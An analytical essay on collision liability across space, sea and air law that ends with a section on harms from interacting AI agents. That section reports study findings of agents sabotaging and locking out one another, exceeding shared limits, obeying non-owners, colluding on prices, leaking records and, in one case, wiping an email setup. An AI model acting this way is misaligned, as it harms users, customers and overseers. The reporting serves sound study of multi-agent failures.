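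Mejia-Kaiser expects the standard to rise as information improves. After the crash the Air Force began offering companies daily checks for collision risks, and by September 2009 about ten companies, including Iridium, had signed up. The Air Force supplied the data "as is" and disclaimed responsibility for what operators did with it. Mejia-Kaiser argues that in a later collision a tribunal might treat operators as knowing whatever they could have learned from this programme. The argument that an operator had no warning would then be much weaker than it was for Iridium.

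### What autonomy adds

Some satellites can now avoid collisions automatically. Chatzipanagiotis thinks that having an AI system choose the manoeuvre makes no difference to who is answerable. The satellite still belongs to a company or agency, and the State still answers for that company's conduct. The claimant has to look for a mistake made before the manoeuvre, such as poor training data, too little testing, missing software updates or no way for a person to intervene.

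Chatzipanagiotis also proposes a minimum standard, under which there is fault if an AI system causes damage that a reasonable human operating a conventional satellite would most likely have avoided. This would help claimants, who could argue from what the satellite did without having to explain its software. But he recognises that the comparison makes no sense for tasks that no human could do, and is too lenient for systems that outperform humans.

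Causation is harder to prove. Under Article III the claimant has to connect a human fault to the satellite's behaviour and that behaviour to the damage. An AI system that keeps learning may do something its operator could not have foreseen, and Chatzipanagiotis concludes that the damage may then be too remote from the fault.

Suppose an operator tests a satellite's steering system for 1,000 hours when a careful operator would have tested it for 5,000, and the satellite later swerves into another one. Anyone could have predicted that a satellite with a poorly tested steering system might hit something, even if nobody could have predicted that exact swerve. The Law Commission describes English negligence as not requiring the exact mechanism of harm to be foreseeable. If a tribunal followed that approach, the operator could not avoid liability just because the manoeuvre was a surprise. The claimant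 would still have to show that another 4,000 hours of testing would probably have revealed the problem, which could be very hard if the system has changed since launch.

AI also brings in more States. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) describes a hypothetical satellite that State A operates with software from a company in State B, a cloud server in State C and a data centre in State D. The working group could not agree on which State should be responsible for the satellite under the Outer Space Treaty. One member thought the software developer's State could be responsible, partly because only that State may be able to supervise the software's maintenance and updates. Others thought responsibility should stay with the State that operates the satellite.

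To make fault easier to judge, Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, proposes classifying space systems by their level of autonomy and setting stricter safety standards where humans have less control. Tribunals could then measure conduct against those standards. Li would also end a State's absolute liability for damage on the ground caused by an AI-controlled object if the State had properly certified the AI. This seems unwise, because a family whose house was hit would have to argue about how engineers tested the software, which is the kind of proof that absolute liability spares them. Li does accept that the present rule should stay until widely accepted certification standards exist.

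### Should absolute liability extend into orbit?

Smith (2012) reports in *Collisions in Space* that calls to revise the Convention mostly concern the need to prove fault. Hertzfeld proposes a limited change that would keep the fault rule between the parties to a collision but make States absolutely liable to uninvolved third parties. In the example of the French satellite, France would only have to show where the fragment came from.

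Hertzfeld mainly argues that the ordinary fault rule, which works for cars and aeroplanes, made sense when space was nearly empty, but that the most useful orbits are now crowded with objects nobody can steer. He thinks such debris could count as "abnormally dangerous" under American law, which imposes strict liability after weighing factors such as how serious the harm is likely to be and whether reasonable care can remove the risk. Treaties on nuclear damage and oil pollution at sea already hold operators strictly liable, up to a cap.

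Hertzfeld also expects that States would behave better if they had to pay for their debris without proof of fault, because they would have reason to require insurance for a satellite's whole life, track objects more closely and share what they know. But he thinks it would be unfair to apply the new rule to objects already in orbit, because States need to regulate operators before they launch. The rule would therefore not help France with a fragment from 2009. It also would not help anyone whose satellite was hit by debris too small to trace.

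Chatzipanagiotis does not discuss Hertzfeld's version, but he rejects a broader reform that would abolish Article III and make States strictly liable for all damage in orbit. In his view, strict liability is usually justified because it protects people who take no part in space activities, and that reason disappears when everyone in an accident is a space operator. He also thinks amending the treaties is unrealistic, because States are extremely reluctant even to discuss new binding rules. He prefers voluntary international rules on space traffic and safety standards that specify results rather than designs. Until those exist, he expects insurance and national law to fill the gaps.

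This is a good argument for keeping the fault rule between Iridium and Russia, but it is less convincing against Hertzfeld's proposal. The French operator chose to go into orbit, but it was much more like a bystander to the 2009 collision, which it took no part in and could not have prevented. France's satellites create similar risks for everyone else, but its payments and receipts could roughly balance over the years only if operators were of similar size, which they no longer are.

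The two reforms could also be combined. Von der Dunk argues that a clear legal duty to limit debris would make fault much easier to judge, which supports Chatzipanagiotis's preference for standards. Standards would help in disputes between the operators involved in a collision, and under Hertzfeld's rule no one else would have to investigate those disputes.

### The hijacked satellite

Absolute liability can also make the wrong party pay. *Closing the Liability Loophole*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, describes a hypothetical case in which a hacker takes over State A's satellite and steers it into State B's. State B's satellite then falls and causes damage in State C. The comment also describes a real operation in 2018, in which hackers using computers in China got into the systems that controlled American satellites and could have changed the satellites' positions.

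State C would not have to prove fault, and neither A nor B could avoid liability by blaming the hacker, who would owe nothing under the Convention. According to the comment, B would probably have to pay C. This seems to overlook Article IV, which makes both States jointly liable when a collision in orbit causes damage on the ground and divides the cost between them according to fault.

The comment contrasts this with the law of the sea, where responsibility depends on control, so a State is not responsible for harm done by pirates who have stolen a ship. It proposes amending the Convention so that States whose satellites have been hijacked bear as little of the loss as possible. That could leave victims of damage on the ground worse off, because the hacker may be unknown or have no money. A better change would be to keep the launching State's duty to pay and give it a right to recover the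 money from whoever took control. The comment suggests that launching States might cooperate more readily if they had some chance of recovering their money.

If the hacker destroys B's satellite and nothing falls to Earth, the fault rule applies. B would have to prove that A was careless, for instance by showing that A's operator had failed to install a security update. If A had taken reasonable precautions, B would have no claim against A for the satellite.

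## Right-of-way rules at sea, in the air and in orbit

International rules determine which of two ships on a collision course should turn, so a court judging a collision can first ask whether that ship did. Aviation has similar rules, and airliners also carry equipment that directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Many satellites now avoid collisions automatically, but no treaty determines which of two satellites should move. Since Article III also leaves fault undefined, a tribunal judging a collision in orbit has to work out what a careful operator would have done.

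### Which ship must turn

The *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* applies to all vessels on the high seas and in connected waters. If two motor vessels are crossing and might collide, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way. A vessel that overtakes another must keep clear of it, and two motor vessels that meet head-on must both turn to starboard. Motor vessels must generally also keep clear of sailing vessels, vessels that are fishing and vessels that cannot manoeuvre.

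Suppose a ferry is heading north and a tanker is approaching from its right, heading west. The ferry must take "early and substantial action" to keep clear, while the tanker must hold its course and speed so that the ferry's crew can predict where it will be. If they collide, a court can compare both ships' tracks with these duties. Without the rule, each side would argue, perhaps correctly, that a reasonable captain in the other's place would have turned.

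The tanker's duty changes as the danger grows. At first it must hold its course. Once it becomes apparent that the ferry is not taking appropriate action, the tanker may manoeuvre. When the ships are so close that the ferry alone can no longer prevent a collision, the tanker must act too. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (1973), the previous rules made a vessel in the tanker's position wait somewhat longer before it could act. The ferry must keep clear throughout, so the tanker's freedom to move does not excuse the ferry's failure to do so.

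The regulations also make uncertainty a poor defence, because a captain who is unsure whether there is a risk of collision, or whether his ship is overtaking another, must assume so.

The regulations usually specify which vessel must move, but they leave much to the crew's judgement, including how early, how far and how fast to move. Every vessel must keep a "proper" look-out and travel at a "safe" speed, and a captain may have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. When fog prevents two ships from seeing each other, the crossing rule does not apply, and both crews must navigate cautiously.

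Courts can take years to settle whether even a definite rule applies. On the night of February 11, 2015, the container ship Ever Smart collided with the tanker Alexandra 1 while leaving the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. Alexandra 1 was moving slowly outside the channel, waiting for a pilot. The two crews could have seen each other for about 23 minutes before the collision. The High Court and the Court of Appeal in London held that the crossing rule did not apply, partly because Alexandra 1 was not on a steady course, and found Ever Smart liable for 80 percent of the damage.

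The UK Supreme Court's *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd* (2021) reversed this. The compass bearing from one ship to the other had stayed the same as they approached, a standard sign of a coming collision that almost any crew can check. That was enough for the crossing rule to apply, so Alexandra 1, which had Ever Smart on her starboard side, should have kept clear. Her owners had argued that the general duty of good seamanship would cover cases outside the crossing rule. The judges answered that two crews are inherently safer if they know which ship must keep clear than if each has to choose an action without knowing what the other will do.

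After seven years, the ruling on who had to give way moved only 10 percent of the damage from one owner to the other. According to a case note on *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd* (2022), the High Court then made Ever Smart bear 70 percent. Alexandra 1 had failed to give way, but Ever Smart had kept no look-out despite a warning from its pilot, and had broken the rule on narrow channels. The crossing rule is probably more useful for helping crews avoid collisions than for helping courts divide the loss.

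### A broken rule and the burden of proof

Safety rules can also make causation easier to prove. In June 1869 the British steamer Pennsylvania, travelling at seven knots in dense fog about 200 miles from Sandy Hook, near New York, hit a sailing ship, the Mary Troop, and cut her in two. Six people drowned. The Mary Troop had been moving at about a mile an hour, and her crew had been ringing a bell, although the law required sailing ships under way to use a foghorn and reserved the bell for ships that were not under way.

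In *The Pennsylvania* (1873), the U.S. Supreme Court found both ships at fault, but the steamer's fault took much more argument to establish. The steamer had a duty to go at a "moderate speed" in fog. Her captain testified that he could not have steered her straight at a lower speed, while another shipmaster, who had once crossed the Atlantic on her as a passenger, recalled that she had run at about four knots for a day without any difficulty. The judges had to weigh this testimony before concluding that seven knots was too fast. They did not have to weigh evidence about the other ship, the Mary Troop, because nobody denied that her crew had used a bell.

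The owners of the Mary Troop argued that using a bell had made no difference, because a good bell carries further than a foghorn. Witnesses disagreed about that, and the judges refused to settle it. They held that when a ship has broken a statutory rule meant to prevent collisions, a court should presume that the breach helped cause the collision. To escape the presumption, the ship must show that her fault "could not have been" a cause. Showing that it probably was not a cause is not enough. The Mary Troop's owners could not meet this standard, because nobody could know how far a horn would have carried that morning or what the steamer's crew would have done if they had heard one. The Mary Troop's crew had also given the steamer false information by ringing a bell, which signalled a ship that was not under way. The judges divided the damages equally, as American shipping law then required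 when both ships were at fault.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that there was a 20 percent chance a foghorn would have prevented the collision, and that the loss was $100,000. Under the ordinary test of causation, the steamer's owners would pay the full $100,000, because the missing horn probably made no difference. Under the presumption, the Mary Troop's owners must rule out that 20 percent chance. They cannot, so they bear $50,000 of the loss.

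A ship can sometimes meet this burden. Counsel for the Mary Troop cited an earlier case, The Farragut, in which the same court disregarded the lack of a special look-out because it evidently had nothing to do with the accident. But there is usually some small chance that obeying the rule would have helped, so a minor breach can cost an owner half of a large loss.

The U.S. Supreme Court justified the presumption mainly as a way to make crews obey the law. The presumption is also arguably fair, because the Mary Troop's crew created the uncertainty by not sounding the horn, and the ship's owners would otherwise have benefited from that uncertainty. But in a suit by the owners of the cargo, Britain's Privy Council blamed the steamer alone for the same collision. It is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the presumption, because the American judges also had fuller evidence.

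### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their distance and altitude. According to slides from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, a unit can handle up to 30 aircraft and repeats its calculations every second. If another aircraft may come too close, the pilots first hear a traffic advisory, which alerts them to look for it. If the danger continues, they hear a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

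The two units coordinate over a data link so that they do not send both aircraft the same way. The first unit to classify the other aircraft as a threat picks a direction and transmits its choice, and the other unit picks the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher identification number reverses its choice. This tie-break works even though the number is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb, provided both units use the same rule and both crews follow their instructions.

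### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, many of them Russian schoolchildren. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and the memory of the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS).

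Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich, who was working alone and also handling a delayed Airbus on a different screen, noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Boeing's crew descended as TCAS instructed, while the Tupolev's crew kept descending on the controller's instruction, although the copilot questioned the descent twice. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate, stayed within about 100 feet of each other in height during the last seconds, and collided at 34,890 feet.

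The aircraft would have avoided each other if both crews had followed the same source of instructions, either TCAS or the controller. If both had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

The general right-of-way rule in aviation is similar to the one at sea: an aircraft must give way to another on its right. The Boeing was flying north and the Tupolev was approaching from its right, so the Boeing, like the ferry in the earlier example, had to give way. But the rule was of little use because the two aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots in the dark, too fast for either crew to avoid the other by sight. The rule also did not relieve pilots of the duty to take whatever action would best prevent a collision.

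The documents governing the Tupolev's crew were contradictory. Their manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction, but BFU also found that the manual's description of TCAS gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The crew had passed a written test on the system but had never practised with it in their simulators, which lacked it. Someone could easily have called their descent a breach of one sentence in the manual, or almost as easily have used another to defend it.

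The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the crew's descent against the TCAS instruction as the immediate causes. Its systemic causes included incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on TCAS and the Swiss air traffic company's practice of letting one controller work alone at night. The BFU's task was to prevent future accidents, and it left blame to the courts.

### Three courts, three kinds of defendant

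In 2006 a court in Constance held Germany liable to Bashkirian Airlines, the Tupolev's operator, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision*. The collision happened over German territory, where Germany had let Zurich control the traffic. The airline had asked for 2.6 million euros, and the court put off deciding the amount. DHL and 19 insurers were suing Germany for another 36 million euros. Bashkirian, whose crew had flown against the TCAS instruction, was itself being sued for 2.5 million euros by the insurer of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company.

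In the criminal case, a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of eight Skyguide employees in September 2007, Swissinfo reported. Three managers received suspended prison sentences of 12 months. The fourth employee convicted, who had been in charge of maintenance that night according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007), received a fine. The judge found that the managers had been careless in leaving a single controller on duty. The managers had blamed the controllers, but the judge held that nobody could use the excuse "that another person could have prevented the disaster" (The Irish Times, *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*).

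In Spain, the families of 30 victims sued the American manufacturers of the TCAS units. In 2012 the Court of Appeal of Barcelona held the manufacturers solely and fully liable because the units had not reversed their instructions once both aircraft were descending and because the pilots' manual was inadequate. BFU had found no evidence that either unit malfunctioned. The findings are compatible because a device can work as intended and still have a defective design.

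These cases had different parties and applied different laws, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But they show that a fault rule does little to settle who is at fault when several parties could each have prevented the harm. A plaintiff could make a plausible case against the controller, his managers, two States, the airline and the manufacturers.

Regulators then removed much of the ambiguity. Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. International procedures now require this unless it would endanger the aircraft, according to *ACAS* (2013), a guide for air traffic controllers. A crew that followed the controller instead would now be breaking a clear rule, and a court would not have to decide which part of a manual the pilots should have followed.

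Engineers also changed the software. Both aircraft had version 7 of TCAS, which could fail to reverse its instructions when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. *TCAS II version 7.1* explains that this can happen when one crew does not follow its instruction. Version 7.1, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated, revised the reversal logic to correct this problem and is now mandatory in European airspace. The change resembles the tanker's duty at sea to act eventually if the ferry does not, because in both cases the designers assumed that someone would sometimes break the rule.

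### Satellites that dodge automatically

SpaceX operates more than 10,000 Starlink internet satellites, which manoeuvre automatically when the calculated chance of a collision is too high. SpaceX (2026) told the American communications regulator that the satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds. They made 148,696 in the previous six months, according to Bela (2026), in *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink*.

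Much of this activity is due to SpaceX's caution. Starlink satellites move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. SpaceX gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000, about 333 times higher. If a Starlink satellite and another company's satellite have a 1 in 100,000 chance of colliding, and the other operator follows the industry standard, only the Starlink satellite moves.

This difference works like an accidental right-of-way rule, because the more cautious operator nearly always gives way. SpaceX reports that, apart from encounters covered by special agreements, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months. One Chinese satellite accounted for 1,809 of Starlink's manoeuvres. The arrangement will become less reliable as other large constellations go up. If their operators adopt thresholds as low as SpaceX's, both satellites in an encounter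 will often try to move.

SpaceX's caution could also be used against it. If national and industry practice help define "due regard", as Chatzipanagiotis suggests, then an operator that lost a satellite in a collision with a Starlink satellite could argue that it had reasonably expected SpaceX to move. SpaceX would reply that a tribunal should not punish it for one lapse from a standard that it adopted voluntarily and that nobody else meets. SpaceX's reply seems fairer, but the other operator's argument would be hard to dismiss if it had chosen not to move its own satellite because it relied on SpaceX's published threshold.

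Manoeuvres do not remove all the risk of collision. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, says in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) that each manoeuvre leaves a collision chance of about one in a million. He expects Starlink to pass a million manoeuvres by about June 2027, which would mean a 63 percent chance of at least one collision if his figure were right. The figure seems too high, since Starlink satellites start manoeuvring when the chance of collision is less than a third of that. If the remaining chance were one in 100 million, the total risk over a million manoeuvres would be about 1 percent. Lewis is still right that small risks add up, so a collision could happen without anyone having been careless.

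### Taking turns

When another operator's satellite passes through the altitudes that Starlink uses, SpaceX often agrees to divide responsibility by time. The other operator is responsible for moving its satellite while the encounter is still a long way off. Nearer the closest approach, the duty shifts to SpaceX, which can still move its own satellite if the other operator hasn't done enough.

Suppose the duty to avoid a collision shifts to SpaceX 12 hours before closest approach. The passing operator can plan a manoeuvre for the day before without worrying that the Starlink satellite will react to it. At the 12-hour point, SpaceX's software checks the new prediction and moves the satellite only if the risk is still too high. The operators do not have to discuss every encounter. If the satellites collide anyway, investigators should be able to tell from the logs whether each operator acted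 when it was responsible. If a tribunal reasoned like the judge in Bülach, the passing operator could not escape blame simply because SpaceX had the last chance to prevent the collision.

Other agreements make only one side responsible for moving. In March 2021 NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, and that NASA would normally not maneuver its own, so that the two would not move into each other's path. A few weeks later, a Starlink satellite and one belonging to OneWeb, a rival internet company, were predicted to pass close to each other. OneWeb said that SpaceX switched off automatic avoidance on its satellite so that only OneWeb's would move. SpaceX denied that the encounter had been a close call. These agreements bind only the parties that make them, and two operators that have never been in contact have not agreed which of them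 should move.

### Gaps in shared position data

A ship's crew can see another ship or detect it by radar, but satellite operators depend heavily on forecasts. An operator can upload its satellite's planned path, with an estimate of the uncertainty, to Space-Track.org, a website the American military uses to check for possible collisions. SpaceX complains that many operators upload nothing, or stop for long periods. Some upload a planned manoeuvre too late for anyone to check it. Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their forecasts nor their contact details. Newly launched satellites can also go unchecked for anywhere from a day to several weeks.

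Inaccurate forecasts may be worse than missing ones. SpaceX has received some that were physically implausible, such as paths that would take a satellite in a stable orbit back into the atmosphere. Others understate their uncertainty, which is harder to notice. If an operator says that its satellite's forecast position is accurate to within 50 metres when the real margin is 500 metres, the calculated collision risk can fall far below SpaceX's threshold although the real risk is above it. The Starlink satellite then keeps to its path, as its rule requires.

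SpaceX has an interest in this account because it wants the regulator to make its competitors report in the same way. But its complaint about bad data fits what independent experts say. Tommaso Sgobba, director of a space safety association, told Pultarova that calculated collision risks are very inaccurate anyway, because nobody can predict changes in air drag, and that satellites are often "dodging ghosts".

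### Two correct manoeuvres and a collision

Suppose satellite P is due to pass 100 metres above satellite Q, which both satellites' operators consider too close. The operators are in different countries and have no agreement with each other. Each satellite's software assumes the other will stay on its path and chooses to move in the direction that suits its own mission, which for both is down.

P moves down by 500 metres, which would take it 400 metres below Q. Q moves down by 380 metres, which would take it 480 metres below P. Either manoeuvre would have been safe alone. Together they leave P 20 metres below Q, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in their paths, and the satellites collide. Each operator can show that its software did what it was supposed to do.

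A tribunal that looked only for the breach of a specific binding rule would probably find no fault, because no rule required either satellite to hold its path. It might do better to look at what the operators did before and after the manoeuvres. Suppose P's operator uploaded its new path six hours in advance and Q's operator uploaded nothing. Q's operator's failure to upload is the most obvious candidate for fault, because P's operator could not allow for a manoeuvre it did not know about, while Q's operator could have seen P's plan and kept its own satellite on its existing path.

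Q's failure to upload its path resembles the missing foghorn on the Mary Troop, but P's State could not rely on the same presumption, because it applies to the breach of a statutory rule and uploading a path is only good practice here. P's State would have to show that P's software would have read the upload and changed P's course in time. If the software checked for new data only once a day, the upload might have made no difference.

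A tribunal might also find fault with the design of the software. By 2026 any operator knows that other satellites may manoeuvre automatically, so it is arguably careless to design software on the assumption that they won't, but this criticism applies to both operators. Both could also have checked the prediction again after moving. The sea regulations require ships to keep checking whether their action has worked until the other vessel is "finally past and clear". If there was still time for another manoeuvre, a tribunal might reasonably find both operators at fault for not checking.

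A simple tie-break rule that made the satellite with the lower catalogue number move and the other hold its path would have prevented the collision. If P had the lower number, it would have passed 400 metres below Q. If Q had also moved, its operator's fault would have been easy to prove. The rule would need an exception for satellites that cannot manoeuvre, like the one at sea for vessels that cannot keep out of the way. Operators would also have to publish which of their satellites can still move, because a table of predicted positions does not show this.

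## How interacting AI agents cause harm

In the hypothetical collision between satellites P and Q, each manoeuvre would have been safe alone. AI agents can likewise cause harm even when none of them is faulty. They may amplify each other's actions in a loop, fail to coordinate their use of something they share, pass an error down a chain of delegation, or cooperate in ways that harm an outsider. A claimant will want to know what each party could have seen beforehand and whether any agent departed from its instructions, since the party behind that agent would be the obvious one to sue.

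A rough test for whether a harm came from the interaction between two agents is to imagine replacing one of them with something that doesn't react. If the harm disappears, the interaction caused it; otherwise, the other agent was causing it alone.

### Feedback loops

The clearest case involves two simple pricing programs. In the spring of 2011, a researcher went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen, the head of the researcher's laboratory, watched the page for days and worked out what the two sellers' programs were doing.

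Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one (both factors also reported in UPI 2011). Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), so they doubled roughly every three days. They peaked on April 18, when bordeebook asked $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping.

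The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. This was again 1.27 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's program was apparently still following its old rule. Eisen told UPI that an Amazon employee had probably stepped in. Under the same two rules, the price would have returned to its peak in 51 days.

Either pricing rule would have been harmless if the other seller had kept its price fixed. Against a fixed price of $100, profnath would have settled at $99.83 and bordeebook at $127.06. Prices kept rising only because the two sellers' multipliers had a product greater than 1.

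Both sellers also had plausible business reasons for their pricing. Profnath presumably owned a copy and wanted to undercut other sellers slightly. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook did not own one and planned to buy profnath's copy if its own good ratings attracted a customer, so it had to charge more than profnath.

Both programs followed their rules, and neither seller could see the other's formula. Either seller could still have stopped the loop alone by capping its own price, just as A or B could have limited its agent's orders to the warehouse. If bordeebook had set a cap of $500, for example, profnath would have settled at $499.15. As far as Eisen's account shows, nobody bought the book at the inflated price or lost any money.

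Trading programs had caused much more serious trouble a year earlier, on May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. The Dow Jones index was briefly down about 9 percent on the day. American regulators traced this flash crash to a program that was selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures and sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and led the first program to sell faster. A five-second automatic pause in futures trading stopped the fall. The regulators' explanation remains disputed, partly because prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating the same market that day.

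Agents built on language models can also get into loops. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own computers. One researcher, who owned none of the agents, told two of them to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Because every answer contained a new question, the exchange had no natural end. It ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is very roughly 45,000 words.

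Both agents followed instructions from someone who had no authority over them. The harm was small, and a limit on the number of replies would have prevented it. In the incident that inspired this test, an owner shut down one of the agents because it seemed to be stuck in a loop with another, but a person had actually been prompting them every few messages.

### Failed coordination

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a laboratory case much like the warehouse jam. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500.

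Asking often is a reasonable tactic for a single agent, but it fails when every agent does it, and copies of the same model tend to behave alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the same name for their branch of a shared coding project. This similarity makes some jams easier to predict, because a firm could test for them by running ten copies of its own agent against one queue. The test would be less informative about a rival's agent built on a different model.

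Agents can also break a shared limit even when each stays within its own. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated office workflows in 1,158 runs using ten different models. In one workflow, five customer-service agents could each grant a customer credit up to a certain amount, while the company capped the customer's total at $40 a quarter. If three agents each granted $15, for example, each credit would be allowed, but the total would be $45. Combined credits exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs.

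The interaction between the agents was only part of the problem. The agents had access to the policy and the customer's payment history, so an agent about to make the last payment could have checked the total. Under pressure to meet performance targets, the agents checked less often and paid more. Two separate companies would normally have no shared payment history, so neither could have foreseen the problem from its own records.

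Coordination is harder still when the agents' instructions conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same piece of software to translate, but told each to use a different programming language and did not mention the other two agents. It ran this test 120 times for each model, for four hours each. Copies of every model tested soon treated each other's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, for example by locking the other agents out. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had shut the others out.

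None of the instructions mentioned sabotage, so a user could fairly object that the agent had gone beyond its task. Each instruction was harmless on its own, and a user who knew only one of them had no reason to expect the agents to conflict. The owner of the shared machine could have seen all three instructions. Similarly, the warehouse operator may have been better placed than A or B to notice the jam developing, even though it ran neither agent.

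Letting agents communicate does not always prevent conflicts. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a coding agent that acknowledged another agent's warning about a conflict, then overwrote that agent's work anyway. Such a failure would be easier to litigate because the log contains both the warning and the decision to go ahead.

### Errors passed down a chain

When agents delegate work, an error can become more convincing as it passes from one agent to the next. Ma and colleagues followed a request for a discount through several agents. In one run, a meeting transcript recorded that a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18 percent discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary left out that caveat. The sales database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved.

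In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval. Errors in the approval status most often first appeared in the status field of the sales database, perhaps because a short field has little room for a phrase like "inclined to support". Later steps also caught mistakes. Wrong information entered during a handoff in 96 cases, and in 60 of them it never reached the customer.

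An agent that makes a mistake when summarising a meeting has the transcript to check against, but a later agent that sees only the resulting database entry has no sign that anything is wrong. The summarising agent's deployer is therefore the natural first target for a claim. But that deployer can argue that others share the blame, because the mistake would have been harmless if a later agent had checked the transcript.

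Permissions can get lost in the same way as facts. In another of the simulated workflows, one agent passed a person's question to a specialist agent with wider access to company records. In 70 of 90 runs, the person received information they had no right to see. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but never did. The first agent forwarded 70 of the specialist's 73 improper disclosures.

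If two companies had run these agents, the specialist's deployer could have argued that its agent was answering a trusted partner, and the other deployer could have argued that it relied on the specialist to withhold anything confidential. The leaks were also selective, which makes them hard to predict from a few tests. In 30 runs with personnel records, staff performance ratings leaked 21 times and pay never did.

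Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow to send the person's permissions along with the question, and the leak did not recur in 20 new runs. One company can make this change by itself, but for questions sent between companies, both would have to adopt the same format and trust what the other sent.

### Cooperation that nobody ordered

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to if each expects the others to respond to a price cut with their own. Economists call this tacit collusion, and AI agents can arrive at it without being told to. Fish and colleagues had language-model agents set prices against each other over many rounds. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which summarises the experiment, prices and profits rose above competitive levels, and small changes in the wording of the instructions could make a large difference. Fish and colleagues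 also inserted worries about a price war into an agent's written reasoning and reran the market from that point. Prices were significantly higher, which suggests that this reasoning helped raise them.

The effect depends heavily on the number and type of agents in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that gave a lot of weight to future profits settled on prices about 22 percent above the competitive level. The markup was 36 percent with three such agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. When one seller used Q-learning, a simpler method that learns the most profitable prices by trial and error, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

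Anthropic found collusion in groups of three to eight agents. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny, using only the public listings. Collusion in groups of up to eight is hard to reconcile with the nearly competitive prices among five agents in another experiment, though the experiments differed in design. The safest conclusion is that a small number of similar agents can keep prices up, and that nobody yet knows how far this extends to a real market with many different sellers.

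Anthropic had set each of its agents to maximise profit, and each one did, so a claimant could not show that an agent had disobeyed its instructions. A firm could test its agent against copies of itself to see whether prices settled too high, but it usually could not test the agent against its competitors' agents, which might behave differently. The firm may also be reluctant to look closely, because sellers profit from high prices while their customers bear the whole loss, often without noticing. In the warehouse jam, by contrast, A and B both lost money.

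Agents can also harm outsiders simply by helping each other. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate tasks on shared software. On tasks with a hidden risk, 43.7 percent of the favours the agents did each other broke something an absent team needed, although a safe alternative always existed. In a follow-up test with one model, telling the agents exactly what their earlier changes had broken roughly halved the rate of harmful favours.

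### Harm that one agent causes alone

Some failures that seem to come from an interaction between agents originate in just one of them. *Agents of Chaos* describes a researcher asking an agent called Ash to compare notes with another, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. Although Ash was also in the conversation, the fault lay in how Flux handled its own messages.

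Ash caused a different problem without another agent's involvement. Someone other than its owner asked it to keep a secret and delete an email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its whole local email setup after the person approved. Its owner had to reinstall the software, and the email was still on the provider's server.

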